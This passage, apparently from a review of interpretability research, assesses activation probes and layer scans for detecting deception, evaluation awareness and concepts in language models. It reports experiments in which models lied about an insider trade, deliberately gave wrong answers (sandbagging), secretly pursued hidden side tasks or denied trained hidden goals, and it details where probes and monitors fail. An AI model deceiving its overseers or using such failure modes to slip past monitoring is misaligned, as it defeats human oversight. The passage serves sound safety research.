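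The researchers tested the probe only on text that Llama had written itself, in four tests. In the first, Llama was a trading assistant that had made an illegal trade on a tip about a merger and then had to report the trade to its manager. In the second, the manager wrote back to ask whether it had known about the merger. In the third, Llama played characters with a reason to lie. In the fourth, it was told to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous science and to answer other questions normally. The researchers averaged the probe's score over each response. The AUROC for separating deceptive from honest responses was 0.999 for the trading reports, 0.974 for the manager's question, 0.964 for the characters and 0.983 for the deliberate wrong answers.

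This is much better evidence of generalisation than the two scans of 2023. Few superficial features could carry over from "The blue whale is the largest animal" to a dishonest trading report. The token scores are also suggestive. In the trading examples, the probe gave high scores before the model had written anything explicitly deceptive, and it could separate honest from deceptive responses even on identical stock phrases. But the model's written reasoning often stated the intention to deceive, so the probe could have picked up the signal from that earlier text. A GPT-4o monitor that read the transcripts did about as well as the probe.

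A monitor also needs a threshold, and this one proved fragile. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set it so that the probe would flag 1 per cent of ordinary chat responses as deceptive, and reported that it then caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work and found that the released code had set the threshold from individual tokens instead of whole responses. With the threshold corrected, the share caught among the role-played characters fell from 96 to 73.2 per cent. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had themselves noticed that moving the probe two layers deeper reduced the share caught in both trading tests to almost zero, although it still separated honest from deceptive responses fairly well. This can happen because AUROC, which measures that separation, compares responses within a scenario, while the threshold comes from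 unrelated chat. If a layer shifts all the scores in a scenario downwards, the AUROC stays the same but the lies may no longer reach the threshold.

Tian, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Representation Engineering Works*, extended the scans to Idefics2-8B, a model that takes images as well as text. They told it to describe a picture as an honest or a dishonest person would, and gave similar instructions for power, fearlessness and fairness. In a dishonest description of the Golden Gate Bridge, the honesty score dropped at tokens that gave a false length or the wrong building material. Power showed mainly in the upper layers and fearlessness in the lower ones. These scans are illustrations without accuracy figures, and the scanned prompts contain the same kind of instruction that was used to find the directions. They show that the method runs on such a model and gives plausible results,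 but they add little evidence that it detects honesty.

Tian and colleagues also propose a theory of why such scans work. Each row of an attention matrix $A$ consists of non-negative weights that add up to 1, so

$$A\mathbf{1} = \mathbf{1},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector with a 1 for every token position. They call this vector the backbone that keeps activity stable across layers, and attribute the differences between concepts to the other eigenvectors. But the equation holds for any text, honest or not, and these eigenvectors describe patterns across token positions. A concept direction is a pattern across the coordinates of one activation, so the theory does not explain why honesty should have one.

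### Monitoring a model as it writes

Companies now use probes in their products, mainly because the model has already computed the activations and reading them takes little extra computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work behind the probes Google DeepMind uses to detect misuse of its Gemini models. The best probes were about as accurate as a separate language model reading the same text, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Using a language model for the 8 per cent of cases where the probe was least certain reduced the error rate below that of either method alone, though with wide margins of error.

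The study covers only what users send to the model, not the text the model generates. Probes trained on short prompts also did badly on long ones, a weakness that matters for long answers. The researchers got better results from probes that kept only the highest-scoring tokens instead of averaging.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that reads the activations of Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters, at every token of a conversation, including those Beam generates. The probe is a small recurrent network, so its score at each token also depends on earlier tokens. The researchers divided conversations into chunks, such as a single request, action or explanation, and labelled each chunk separately. If a user makes a harmful request and the model refuses, they label the request harmful and the refusal harmless.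 The probe therefore has to find where the harm occurs, which is close to what a scan across tokens is supposed to do.

With thresholds that flagged at most 5 per cent of harmless conversations, the probe detected 93.1 per cent of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7 per cent for a text-only monitor based on the language model Kimi K3. When the researchers replayed a set of earlier attacks on Beam, they estimated that the probe would have cut the success rate from 8.27 to 0.56 per cent. These results are strong evidence that activations can track a complex property through a long text. They do not show that activations reveal anything hidden, because a language model had assigned all the labels by reading the text.

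The largest study of deception so far is *Telling FIBS*, whose training set contains 163,016 transcripts. It aims to detect knowing falsehoods, statements that the model believes to be false. In nearly all the training examples, the transcript itself shows what is true, for instance in a web search result that the model then misreports. The researchers balanced lies against honest statements and controlled for text length and the number of messages, so the probe could not rely on those features.

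They tested the probes on AI agents that carried out a task for a user while secretly pursuing a second one. After each step, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's score for the answer "No" with its score for "Yes". The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of tasks and 0.980 on another, slightly ahead of the best monitors that read the agents' actions. The gap was wider when the threshold allowed only 1 per cent false alarms. At that threshold, on the largest Qwen3.5 model, one probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after the secret task began than Kimi K3 did.

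These probes are less like a layer scan than the earlier ones, because they respond to an inserted question and the most powerful is a small transformer that combines six layers and many tokens. Together, the separate linear probes for those layers came within 0.05 AUROC of the transformer on most of the larger models, but on Kimi K3 they reached 0.89 while the more complex probes reached 0.98. Much of the signal therefore seems to be linear, but not always all of it.

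### Whether a lie detector detects only lies

A detector that catches every lie is still of little use if it also fires on many things that are not lies. Zou and colleagues saw signs of this in their first examples. In the honest answer about the D-, the detector fired on the words "say that I did better", where the model was only talking about lying. A similar detector for immorality fired on the words "use the gun" in a harmless reply. The researchers acknowledged that it might not reliably track intent. A correction detector with the same weakness would fire on a passage about proofreading.

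A 2024 test examined the problem directly with a detector built by much the same method on Mistral-7B's activations. The detector recognised lies and made-up facts, but it also fired when the model wrote fiction, produced working code or solved a simple puzzle correctly. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, summarise the result as high sensitivity and low specificity, and say the detector mostly separated the recall of facts from other tasks. The contrast set helps explain this, because it contains only plain facts under two instructions and so has no examples from which a detector could learn to tell a lie from a story. When the tester added fiction to the honest side of the training data, a logistic regression probe stopped firing on fiction but still fired on code and reasoning.

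The probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had related problems. It often scored honest answers in the test scenarios higher than almost any ordinary chat response. One character who honestly confessed to exaggerating their role in a project scored at the very top of the range for ordinary chat. The probe was probably responding to situations in which deception would be useful, as well as to deception itself. This also helped its headline results, because ordinary chat contains few such situations and deceptive responses can easily exceed a threshold based on it.

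Zou and colleagues thought the extra responses made it more likely that their direction was related to dishonesty, because thinking about a lie and telling one may involve some of the same activity. This explanation is plausible, and if it is right, "the model is engaging the concept of lying" would be a fair description of a high score. But accepting it means giving up the stronger claim that the model is lying at that token.

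Natarajan and colleagues reply that there are many kinds of deception and that we should not expect one probe to detect them all. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, facts, tokens and layers. The wording of the honest and dishonest instructions accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance, and the layer for 2.7 per cent. They then wrote instructions for particular kinds of deception, such as concealment and lying under pressure. Averaged over ten datasets, the standard probe had an AUROC of 0.689 and the best single alternative had 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

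The last figure overstates what a monitor would achieve, because the researchers chose each probe after seeing how it did on that dataset. They report similar gains in experiments with synthetic data when the kind of deception is known in advance. Cooney and colleagues tried the more varied training data on 31 models and found no general benefit, with median accuracy falling slightly from 0.84 to 0.81, but they did not test matching a probe to a known threat.

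Natarajan and colleagues also argue that the probes capture an *intention* to deceive, since the subject of the training facts hardly affected performance and the statements break off before they become true or false. This rules out a probe that merely recognises false sentences, but the probes could still be recognising the instruction to deceive, which would explain why the wording of that instruction had a large effect.

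A more modest reply is that a detector can be useful without being specific. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors will be one of many tools for finding misbehaviour, from a strong hope, that they will justify confident claims about what a model believes. A detector that fires on something close to lying is acceptable for the weak hope. They consider the weak hope plausible and the strong hope well out of reach. They trained models to hide a behaviour or belief, and kept only cases where the written reasoning showed that the model knew what it was hiding. The balanced accuracy of the 2025 type of probe was 0.85 when they prompted the original models to lie, but fell to a median of 0.52 on the trained models (chance is 0.5).

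The best answer to the specificity objection would be a detector that separates a lie from an honest statement in the same words. *Telling FIBS* comes close, using models trained to have a hidden goal and deny it, most of them from the study by Cooney and colleagues. In one comparison, two models made the same denial, which was a lie for one and true for the other. With the reasoning removed, a probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995. The models have different weights, so part of the difference may be unrelated to lying. *Telling FIBS* therefore also compares denials within each model, some about its real goal and some about goals it did not have. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for the last.

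These results are hard to explain if the probes respond only to the wording or to the general topic of deception. There are still two reasons for caution. First, comparing the probabilities that the model gave to "Yes" and "No" when asked whether it had been truthful worked about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908. Second, the researchers argue that the model with the lowest score, which was trained to do badly at mathematics, may not believe that it has a hidden goal. They support this by showing that the AUROC rises to 0.93 once the context contains an example of the behaviour. They may be right, but without independent evidence of what the model believes, researchers could explain any failed detection by saying that the model lacked the belief.

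Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, ran a similar test on single directions, which are much closer to those in a layer scan. In each case, a model answered a dangerous question with the same sentence, "I do not know the answer," which was sometimes a lie and sometimes honest. Directions that contrasted deceptive with honest characters did no better than random directions in Llama and Qwen models, were borderline in Gemma, and succeeded in one case in Mistral. On ordinary replies, these directions had mostly tracked the wording of a denial.

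The researchers then built a direction for knowledge instead of honesty by contrasting questions the model could answer with questions nobody could, such as private details about real places. They put the same denial after each question. This direction separated lies from honest denials in two of the four models and narrowly in a third. The lies and honest denials answered different questions, so the test controls for the wording of the reply but not for the subject. Even so, the result suggests that a scan for lying may work better with a direction for what the model knows than with one labelled "honesty".

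## The case that a scan reflects how its direction was built

Researchers build a direction labelled "honesty" from texts they choose. In the deception probes of Natarajan and colleagues, the wording of the instructions mattered far more than the layer. Other researchers go further and argue that a score may depend more on how researchers built and tested the direction than on the model. Much of their evidence concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, because researchers have compared many models using directions for it.

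### Control tasks

When a probe predicts a property accurately, the activations may contain that property in a usable form, or the probe may have learned the task itself. To tell these apart, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, also trained probes on a control task with random answers. Their main example was labelling each word with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can predict these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

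A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real labels and 71.2 per cent on the random ones. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, so its high accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two accuracies selectivity. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can change which one looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). One explanation is that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer, which helps the probe guess its part of speech.

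This control needs adapting for a difference in means. Computing two averages leaves little room for memorising, and researchers often test the direction on texts from another source. The main freedom lies in choosing the texts to contrast. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, therefore randomises the labels in the contrast set instead. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the activations for the two texts in pair $i$, a null direction is

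$$d(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,(a_i - b_i), \qquad s_i \in \{-1,+1\},$$

with every sign chosen at random. If all the signs were $+1$, this would be the ordinary difference in means. Random signs largely cancel whatever consistently separates the two sides, while the model, the texts and the scoring rule stay the same. The score of a null direction shows what the rest of the procedure can produce without the concept.

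### Thirty-six ways to announce a test

Two studies differ on whether larger models are more aware of being tested. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, found that awareness rose with size across 15 models. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, found no steady trend over six sizes of Qwen 2.5 and a decline over three sizes of Gemma 2. Noël describes the overall relationship between size and awareness as positive in the first study and negative in the second.

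To see whether the choice of prompt could explain this, Noël wrote six framings that present a prompt as an evaluation and six that present it as ordinary use, or deployment. Combining them gave 36 contrasts, all wrapped around exactly the same task text. Each contrast produced a direction, which Noël tested on 400 prompts from an existing dataset. The score was the largest distance of the AUROC from 0.5 at any layer:

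$$\max_\ell \,\lvert \mathrm{AUROC}_\ell - 0.5 \rvert.$$

This measure ignores which class scores higher, so 0 means chance and 0.5 means perfect separation in either direction. The table gives the scores of four Qwen2.5 models for three of the contrasts. All three use the same evaluation framing, in which an oversight team watches the session. The last column gives the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size.

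| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private chat with an ordinary person | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who happened to write the first framing would conclude that awareness grows with size, while the third would lead to the opposite conclusion. Across all 36 contrasts, the correlations ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, with 21 positive and 15 negative. Both published correlations fall within this range.

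Extreme correlations are easy to get with four models. The −0.82 comes almost entirely from the smallest model, since the other three scores are within 0.002 of each other. But the trends are not just noise from the choice of test prompts. When Noël split those prompts into random halves and calculated each contrast's trend on both, the two sets of slopes had a correlation of 0.776. Both positive and negative trends also appeared in two other model families, Qwen3 and OLMo-2, although most of the trends there were positive.

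For a layer scan, comparing the directions themselves matters more. Two directions built from the same framings but different task texts had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions built from different framings averaged only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. The first figure is high because the task text appears on both sides of the subtraction and mostly cancels, leaving the effect of the framing. Even a single task text gave almost the same direction as the full set.

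Noël attributes 27.3 per cent of the variance in the directions to a part common to all the contrasts, 39.9 per cent to the evaluation framing and 31.5 per cent to the deployment framing. The average cosine of 0.37 includes pairs of directions that share one of their two framings. For pairs that share neither, these percentages imply a cosine of about 0.27. The common part might be the concept of being evaluated or something else the framings share. For example, the deployment framings in the table all say that nobody is grading or reviewing the session, so words about evaluation appear on both sides of the contrast.

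### Why more framings help and more test items do not

Noël analyses the scores with generalizability theory, a method from psychological testing that divides the variation in a set of scores among its sources. In the four Qwen2.5 models, differences between the models accounted for 0.8 per cent of the variance. A much larger part came from the interaction between model and framing, meaning that different framings favoured different models. The reliability of a comparison between models, with $k$ framings and $n$ blocks of test items, is

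$$R = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{f}{k} + \dfrac{t}{n} + \dfrac{r}{kn}}.$$

Here $f$ is the variance that arises because different framings favour different models, $t$ is the corresponding variance for test items, and $r$ is the remaining variance. Each is divided by the variance due to the models themselves. A reliability of 1 would mean that the observed differences between models come entirely from the models, and researchers conventionally want at least 0.80.

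Noël's results imply that $f$ is about 46 and $t$ about 3.4. One framing and one block of items give a reliability of 0.018. With unlimited items but one framing, the last two terms disappear and the reliability rises only to $1/(1+46) \approx 0.021$. With unlimited framings and the four blocks that Noël used, it rises to $1/(1+3.4/4) \approx 0.54$. More items average out the peculiarities of individual items, but they all use the same direction, so if that direction suits one model better than another, every new item repeats the bias.

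Without more items, no number of framings would reach 0.80 here. Noël estimates that about nine framings would be enough if the models differed as much as the published scores suggest, and the differences measured in OLMo-2 led to a figure of ten.

A share as low as 0.8 per cent can mean that the measurement is poor, but it can also mean that the models hardly differ, and four models from one family may well be similar. Averaged over all 36 contrasts, their scores span only 0.023, compared with 0.102 in the published results. Single framings produce much larger differences than this, and the top-scoring models vary with the framing, which is more damaging than the low share.

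Details of the procedure also affect the results. Noël scored the models with 12 versions of the method, which all fit the published description but differed in details such as which layers to include and how the prompt file marks line breaks. The choice of version accounted for 27.5 per cent of the variance in that analysis, more than any other single source.

### How well a meaningless direction can score

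The test set's evaluation prompts are mostly artificial multiple-choice questions, while its deployment prompts are real user requests. Noël found that a simple classifier using only word counts, without a language model, could separate them with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" and "would" indicated evaluation, while "write" and "me" indicated deployment. Any direction that responds to prompt format will therefore do well on this test, even if it has nothing to do with being evaluated.

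Even a random direction can separate such classes to some extent. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the class means of the test prompts, $\Sigma$ the covariance within the classes and $d$ the number of dimensions. Along a random unit direction, the expected squared gap between the means is $\lVert\delta\rVert^2/d$, and the expected variance within the classes is $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/d$. The dimension cancels when we divide one by the other, which gives approximately

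$$\mathrm{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and we count separation in either direction. A ratio $\lVert\delta\rVert^2/\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ of only 0.06 is enough for an AUROC of 0.57. That is the average Noël's measurements predict for a single layer, and the observed average was 0.599. Taking the best layer raises the score further.

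Noël then applied the random-sign control to four of Manek's models. Manek's released code contains two prompt formats and no record of which one produced the published scores, so Noël tried both. In the eight resulting comparisons, null directions reached between 70 and 116 per cent of the published score. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score was 0.190, while the null directions averaged 0.220 with one format and 0.203 with the other. One model beat the null directions by at least two standard deviations with the first format only, and two others did so with the second only.

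These percentages do not measure how much of a score is spurious, because the contributions of format and concept don't add up. The control is also flawed because random signs rarely balance exactly, so a null direction keeps some of the original direction, and a score that ignores sign will count it. This leftover should be small for Manek's contrast set, where the difference from a single pair has a cosine of only 0.138 with the full direction. It would be large for Noël's framings, where every pair gives nearly the same difference. Random signs would then mostly return the original direction, possibly reversed, making the control far too strict.

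Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested the effect of format more directly by rewriting ordinary user requests as benchmark questions. A probe trained in the usual way, to distinguish benchmark questions from chat messages, classified 94.5 per cent of the rewritten requests as evaluation. Rewriting requests in a formal academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect. The results were nearly the same at every layer reported, from layer 8 to layer 31. A scan with this probe would have shown a strong and consistent signal for the wrong property, so agreement across layers does not protect against a badly chosen contrast set.

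When Devbunova trained a probe on both formats for both classes, the error on rewritten requests fell to 7.2 per cent. This suggests the activations contain information beyond format. But the training and test prompts came from the same four sources, so this probe may partly have learned to recognise the sources.

### Choosing the best of many layers

Reporting the best layer inflates the result even when the test set is sound. Suppose a direction carries no signal at any of ten independent layers, and the AUROCs scatter around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, roughly what one would expect with 67 texts in each class. A layer chosen in advance has an expected AUROC of 0.5. But the largest of ten independent values from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best layer has an expected AUROC of

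$$0.5 + 1.54 \times 0.05 \approx 0.58.$$

With 30 independent layers it would be about 0.60. Adjacent layers in a real model are similar because the residual stream carries most of its contents forward, so 30 layers offer fewer than 30 independent chances.

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured the effect of choosing the best layer, using 45 pairs of true and false statements. In each of 200 runs, Vicidomini randomly swapped the labels within pairs, repeated the whole search over 29 layers and recorded the best AUROC. These AUROCs averaged 0.588, and 5 per cent of them exceeded 0.664. With the correct labels the AUROC was 0.938, so choosing the best layer cannot explain that result.

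Weaker results are harder to interpret. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) report the best and average AUROC across layers for each of 20 models. In the 2-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Gemma 2, the best of 25 layers reached 0.687, while the average was 0.477. They take a large gap to mean that the signal is confined to certain layers. That may be true, but the maximum of 25 noisy values would also exceed their average.

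Larger test sets reduce this problem because the scatter shrinks with the square root of the number of texts. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) looks for signs in the activations that a question lacks necessary information. Its lowest main AUROC, 0.686 on 423 examples, remained highly significant after a correction for searching 49 layers.

Layer selection also cannot explain how well Noël's null directions separated the test prompts. With 200 prompts in each class, sampling gives the AUROC a standard deviation of about 0.029, so the best of 30 independent layers would have an expected AUROC of about 0.57, even counting separation in either direction. The null directions for Qwen2.5-7B averaged above 0.70. Most of that separation must come from real differences between the two kinds of test prompt, which collecting more prompts of the same kinds would not remove.

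### The trace that fine-tuning leaves

Some researchers contrast two versions of a model instead of two sets of prompts. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned (further trained) one version of each of five models on correct answers and another on plausible wrong ones, using LoRA. This method leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. Linear probes separated the "honest" and "dishonest" activations with an AUROC of 1.000 by layer 1, 2 or 3 in four of the models, and 0.9997 at layer 23 in the fifth and smallest. The same procedure on the original models reached only 0.725 to 0.838.

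A scan of these results would seem to show dishonesty in the first few layers even if the probes were detecting only the effects of fine-tuning. Zolfaghari also trained pairs of adapters on random sets of data unrelated to honesty, and probes separated those with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 from layer 1 onwards. A probe can therefore use the trace that fine-tuning leaves in the activations to identify the version of the model, without detecting anything about honesty.

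Zolfaghari argues that the honesty signal is largely separate from this trace, because the two directions had an average cosine similarity below 0.05 in every model. This is weak evidence, since unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions nearly always have a cosine close to zero, and each pair of adapters may leave a different trace. A low cosine shows that the honest and dishonest versions do not differ along the same direction as the control pair, but they could still differ along a trace of their own. Removing the control pair's direction did make the honesty probe less confident, increasing its loss by 3.7 to 23.4 per cent.

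When Zolfaghari reworded the questions, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends heavily on wording. This is hard to reconcile with the probes' almost perfect transfer to exam questions on quite different subjects in four of the models. The original computing environment had been lost, so the adapters used for the rewording test may have differed from the original ones, which could explain part of the fall.

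A correction direction made by contrasting a reasoning model with its base model would have the same problem, because it would include everything else the extra training changed.

### Replies to the critique

Noël says the critique is about a measurement method, not about whether models represent being evaluated. Devbunova also does not claim that models lack this awareness. A poor direction may fail to isolate a concept that the model does represent. The truth direction that Vicidomini tested shows that a direction can clearly exceed what chance and layer selection produce.

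Passing such a test does not show that the direction tracks the intended concept in general. Vicidomini built a truth direction from affirmative statements alone. It separated true from false among new affirmative statements with an AUROC of 0.981, but its AUROC on negated statements was 0.079, meaning it ranked nearly all the false ones above the true ones. The direction had captured a real regularity in the model, but one that depended on the kind of sentence used to build it.

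Heidari and colleagues provide some evidence against this view. Their evaluation directions, built from closely matched pairs, exceeded an AUROC of 0.7 at the best layer in all six models they tested, while random directions stayed near 0.5 at every layer. Their control is weaker than Noël's because it keeps the sign of the separation, so random directions that separate the classes in opposite ways can average out to 0.5. Their test prompts differ in topic, style and length as well as purpose. The result suggests that the matched pairs captured something random directions lack, but part of that could be format.

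The size of Noël's effects is also uncertain. The main analysis uses four small models from one family, which is very little data for estimating how much models differ. The model accounted for 3.2 per cent of the variance in Qwen3 and 13.1 per cent in OLMo-2. Reliability with a single framing reached 0.263 in OLMo-2, still far below 0.80. In all three families, the interaction between model and framing was larger than the differences between models.

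At least one published result survived reanalysis. Noël estimated how much choosing the best layer had inflated the scores of Chaudhary and colleagues. Subtracting that amount lowered the correlation between score and model size only from 0.600 to 0.561. Noël could not apply the null-direction control, which would have required running all 15 models again, so the result has passed only the easier of the two tests. The reanalysis gave less support to Manek's claim that the peak layer shifts with model size, because the peak layer varied widely when Noël resampled the test items.

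A layer scan usually compares tokens and layers within one model, so the figures on comparing models don't apply to it directly. If a correction score rises between "make" and the full stop before "Wait", the wording of the contrast set can't explain the rise by having changed, because the same direction produced both scores. But the low cosine between directions from different framings was measured within each model, so it does apply to a scan. A researcher who worded the correction prompts differently might get a direction whose score peaks at another token. If several differently worded contrast sets all produced a peak at the full stop, the peak would be much harder to attribute to the wording of any one of them.

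## The case that only intervention can locate a concept

Suppose many differently worded contrast sets all gave correction directions that peaked at the full stop before "Wait". The information behind the peak might still have no effect on what the model writes, because a direction can pick out any part of the residual stream, including parts that don't affect any later layer.

Some researchers argue that reading activations is not enough to locate a concept. In their view, a model uses a concept at a given layer and token only if changing the activation there changes the model's behaviour. A score read from activations can be perfectly accurate and still fail to identify where the model uses the concept.

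### Four tests of a direction

Zou and colleagues accepted much of this argument in 2023, although their honesty scans rely on reading. They proposed four kinds of test for a direction, including termination and recovery. Termination resembles lesion studies in neuroscience, in which researchers find out what a brain can no longer do after damage to one part. Recovery resembles genetics experiments that restore a missing gene to see whether a function returns.

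| Test | What researchers do | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Score new texts along the direction | The activations contain information about the concept |
| Manipulation | Add or subtract the direction while the model runs | A change along the direction can change the behaviour |
| Termination | Remove the direction and measure what the model loses | The behaviour depends on the direction |
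| Recovery | Remove the concept from the activations, then restore only the part along the direction | That part is enough to produce the behaviour |

A layer scan tests only for correlation, however many layers and tokens it covers. In an experiment by Zou and colleagues on utility, meaning how pleasant a scenario is, logistic regression ranked the scenarios most accurately, but adding or subtracting the direction it found barely changed how positive the model's continuations were. Choosing a direction by accuracy alone would therefore have selected one with little influence on the model.

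Reading and intervention can also work together. In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) told LLaMA-2-70b-chat to lie in answer to true-or-false questions, then looked for where the lying arose in the network, using linear probes and activation patching, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another. If activations from an honest run make a lying run answer honestly, they must carry something that distinguishes the two runs. The two methods pointed to five of the model's 80 layers. Intervening on 46 attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) within those five layers, less than 1 per cent of the model's 5,120 heads, made the lying model answer honestly across many prompts.

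This is much stronger evidence of location than a high score would be, but it is less clear what the researchers located. The model lied because a prompt told it to, so the 46 heads may pass on the instruction and have no special connection with dishonesty. A model that lied without being told to might use other heads.

### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

A direction that detects a concept well can still be a poor way to steer towards it. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain this by breaking the effect of a direction into three factors. They first choose the tokens that express the concept, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal. Let $r_i$ be 1 if token $i$ is one of them and 0 otherwise. If $p_i$ is the probability that token $i$ comes next, the concept's total probability is $\sum_i r_i p_i$.

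Now add a small vector $v$ to an activation $h$. The remaining layers turn this into a change in the logits, approximately

$$\delta = J_h v,$$

where the Jacobian $J_h$ is the matrix of rates at which each logit changes with each coordinate of $h$. The softmax then turns the new logits into probabilities. To first order, the probability of token $i$ changes by

$$\Delta p_i \approx p_i\Big(\delta_i - \sum_j p_j \delta_j\Big).$$

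A token therefore gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average, with each token weighted by its current probability. Adding up the changes for the concept's tokens gives the covariance of $r$ and $\delta$ under the distribution $p$. Any covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

$$\sum_i r_i\,\Delta p_i \;\approx\; \mathrm{Cov}_p(r,\delta) \;=\; \underbrace{\sigma_p(\delta)}_{\text{capacity}} \;\times\; \underbrace{\sigma_p(r)}_{\text{responsiveness}} \;\times\; \underbrace{\mathrm{Corr}_p(r,\delta)}_{\text{alignment}}.$$

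Capacity is how much the vector changes the logits relative to one another. Responsiveness depends only on the concept's current probability. It is greatest at 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as the probability approaches 0 or 1. Alignment is positive if the logits that rise most tend to belong to the concept's tokens, and negative if they tend to belong to others.

For example, suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, "Wait", "So" and "The", with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and only "Wait" expresses correction. If a vector raises the logit of "Wait" by one unit and leaves the others unchanged, the first-order effect on the probability of "Wait" is $0.2 \times (1 - 0.2) = 0.16$. If the vector raises the logit of "So" by one unit instead, the effect on the probability of "Wait" is $0.2 \times (0 - 0.5) = -0.10$.

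| Change in the logits | Capacity | Responsiveness | Alignment | Effect on "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait" rises by 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.16 |
| "So" rises by 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.5 | −0.10 |
| All three rise by 1 | 0 | 0.40 | undefined | 0 |
| "Wait" rises by 1, from a probability of 0.01 | 0.0995 | 0.0995 | 1 | 0.0099 |

The vector that raises "So" has the largest capacity in the table, but it makes a correction less likely. A vector that raises every logit equally changes no probabilities, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. In the last row, the same change to "Wait" has about one-sixteenth of its earlier effect because the token was already so unlikely. These figures are rates of change, so they are accurate only for small steps. A full unit would raise the probability of "Wait" from 0.2 to about 0.405, an increase of 0.205 instead of 0.16.

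A layer scan shows none of the three factors. The projection score $v^\top h$ depends only on the direction $v$ and the activation $h$, while the effect of adding $v$ also depends on the remaining layers and the current probabilities. Two tokens can have the same score at the same layer even though adding $v$ would produce a correction at one and suppress a correction at the other.

Shafran and Geva measured the factors for 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust and geographic locations, in Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. A language model wrote texts that expressed each concept, along with neutral texts. The researchers defined a concept's vocabulary as the tokens that occurred only in the texts expressing it. In the main experiment, they took 16,000 passages of web text, added each concept's difference-in-means direction at one of the last eight tokens, and measured how the probability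 of the concept's vocabulary changed at the end of the passage. For each factor, they then compared the cases in its highest quarter with those in its lowest.

Low capacity reduced the effect by 84 per cent and low responsiveness by 95 per cent. Low alignment could reverse it, so that adding a concept's own direction made its words less likely. Part of this result follows from arithmetic, because a product is small whenever one of its factors is. The arithmetic strictly applies only to tiny changes, but the experiment shows that it also predicts the effects of larger ones well. The experiment also shows that ordinary text contains every combination of high and low factors.

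The results for the separate factors are less predictable. At a typical activation, the next-token probabilities were sensitive to the equivalent of only 23 to 47 directions, depending on the model, or about 1 per cent of the available dimensions. Difference-in-means directions had 26 per cent more capacity than linear probes, which fits the weak steering of logistic regression in the utility experiment. As long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5 per cent of the probability that steering added went to tokens that were already among the most likely 2.5 per cent. Random directions showed the same pattern, so the limit seems to come from the context rather than the choice of direction.

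Alignment also varied with the context. For each activation, Shafran and Geva calculated the direction that would most increase the concept's probability. In most models, the best directions for the same concept in two contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2. A direction taken from another context had at most 40 per cent of the alignment of the best local one, and less than 10 per cent in early layers. A scan with one direction per layer therefore cannot show how much influence that direction has at each token.

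The best token to intervene on may not be the one just before the word of interest. Shafran and Geva gave a model the text "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" and added a direction for green at different tokens. The last token had the highest capacity, but the alignment was 0.14 there and 0.88 at the earlier word "green". Adding the direction at "green" had 3.2 times the first-order effect on the probability of answering "green" that adding it at the last token had.

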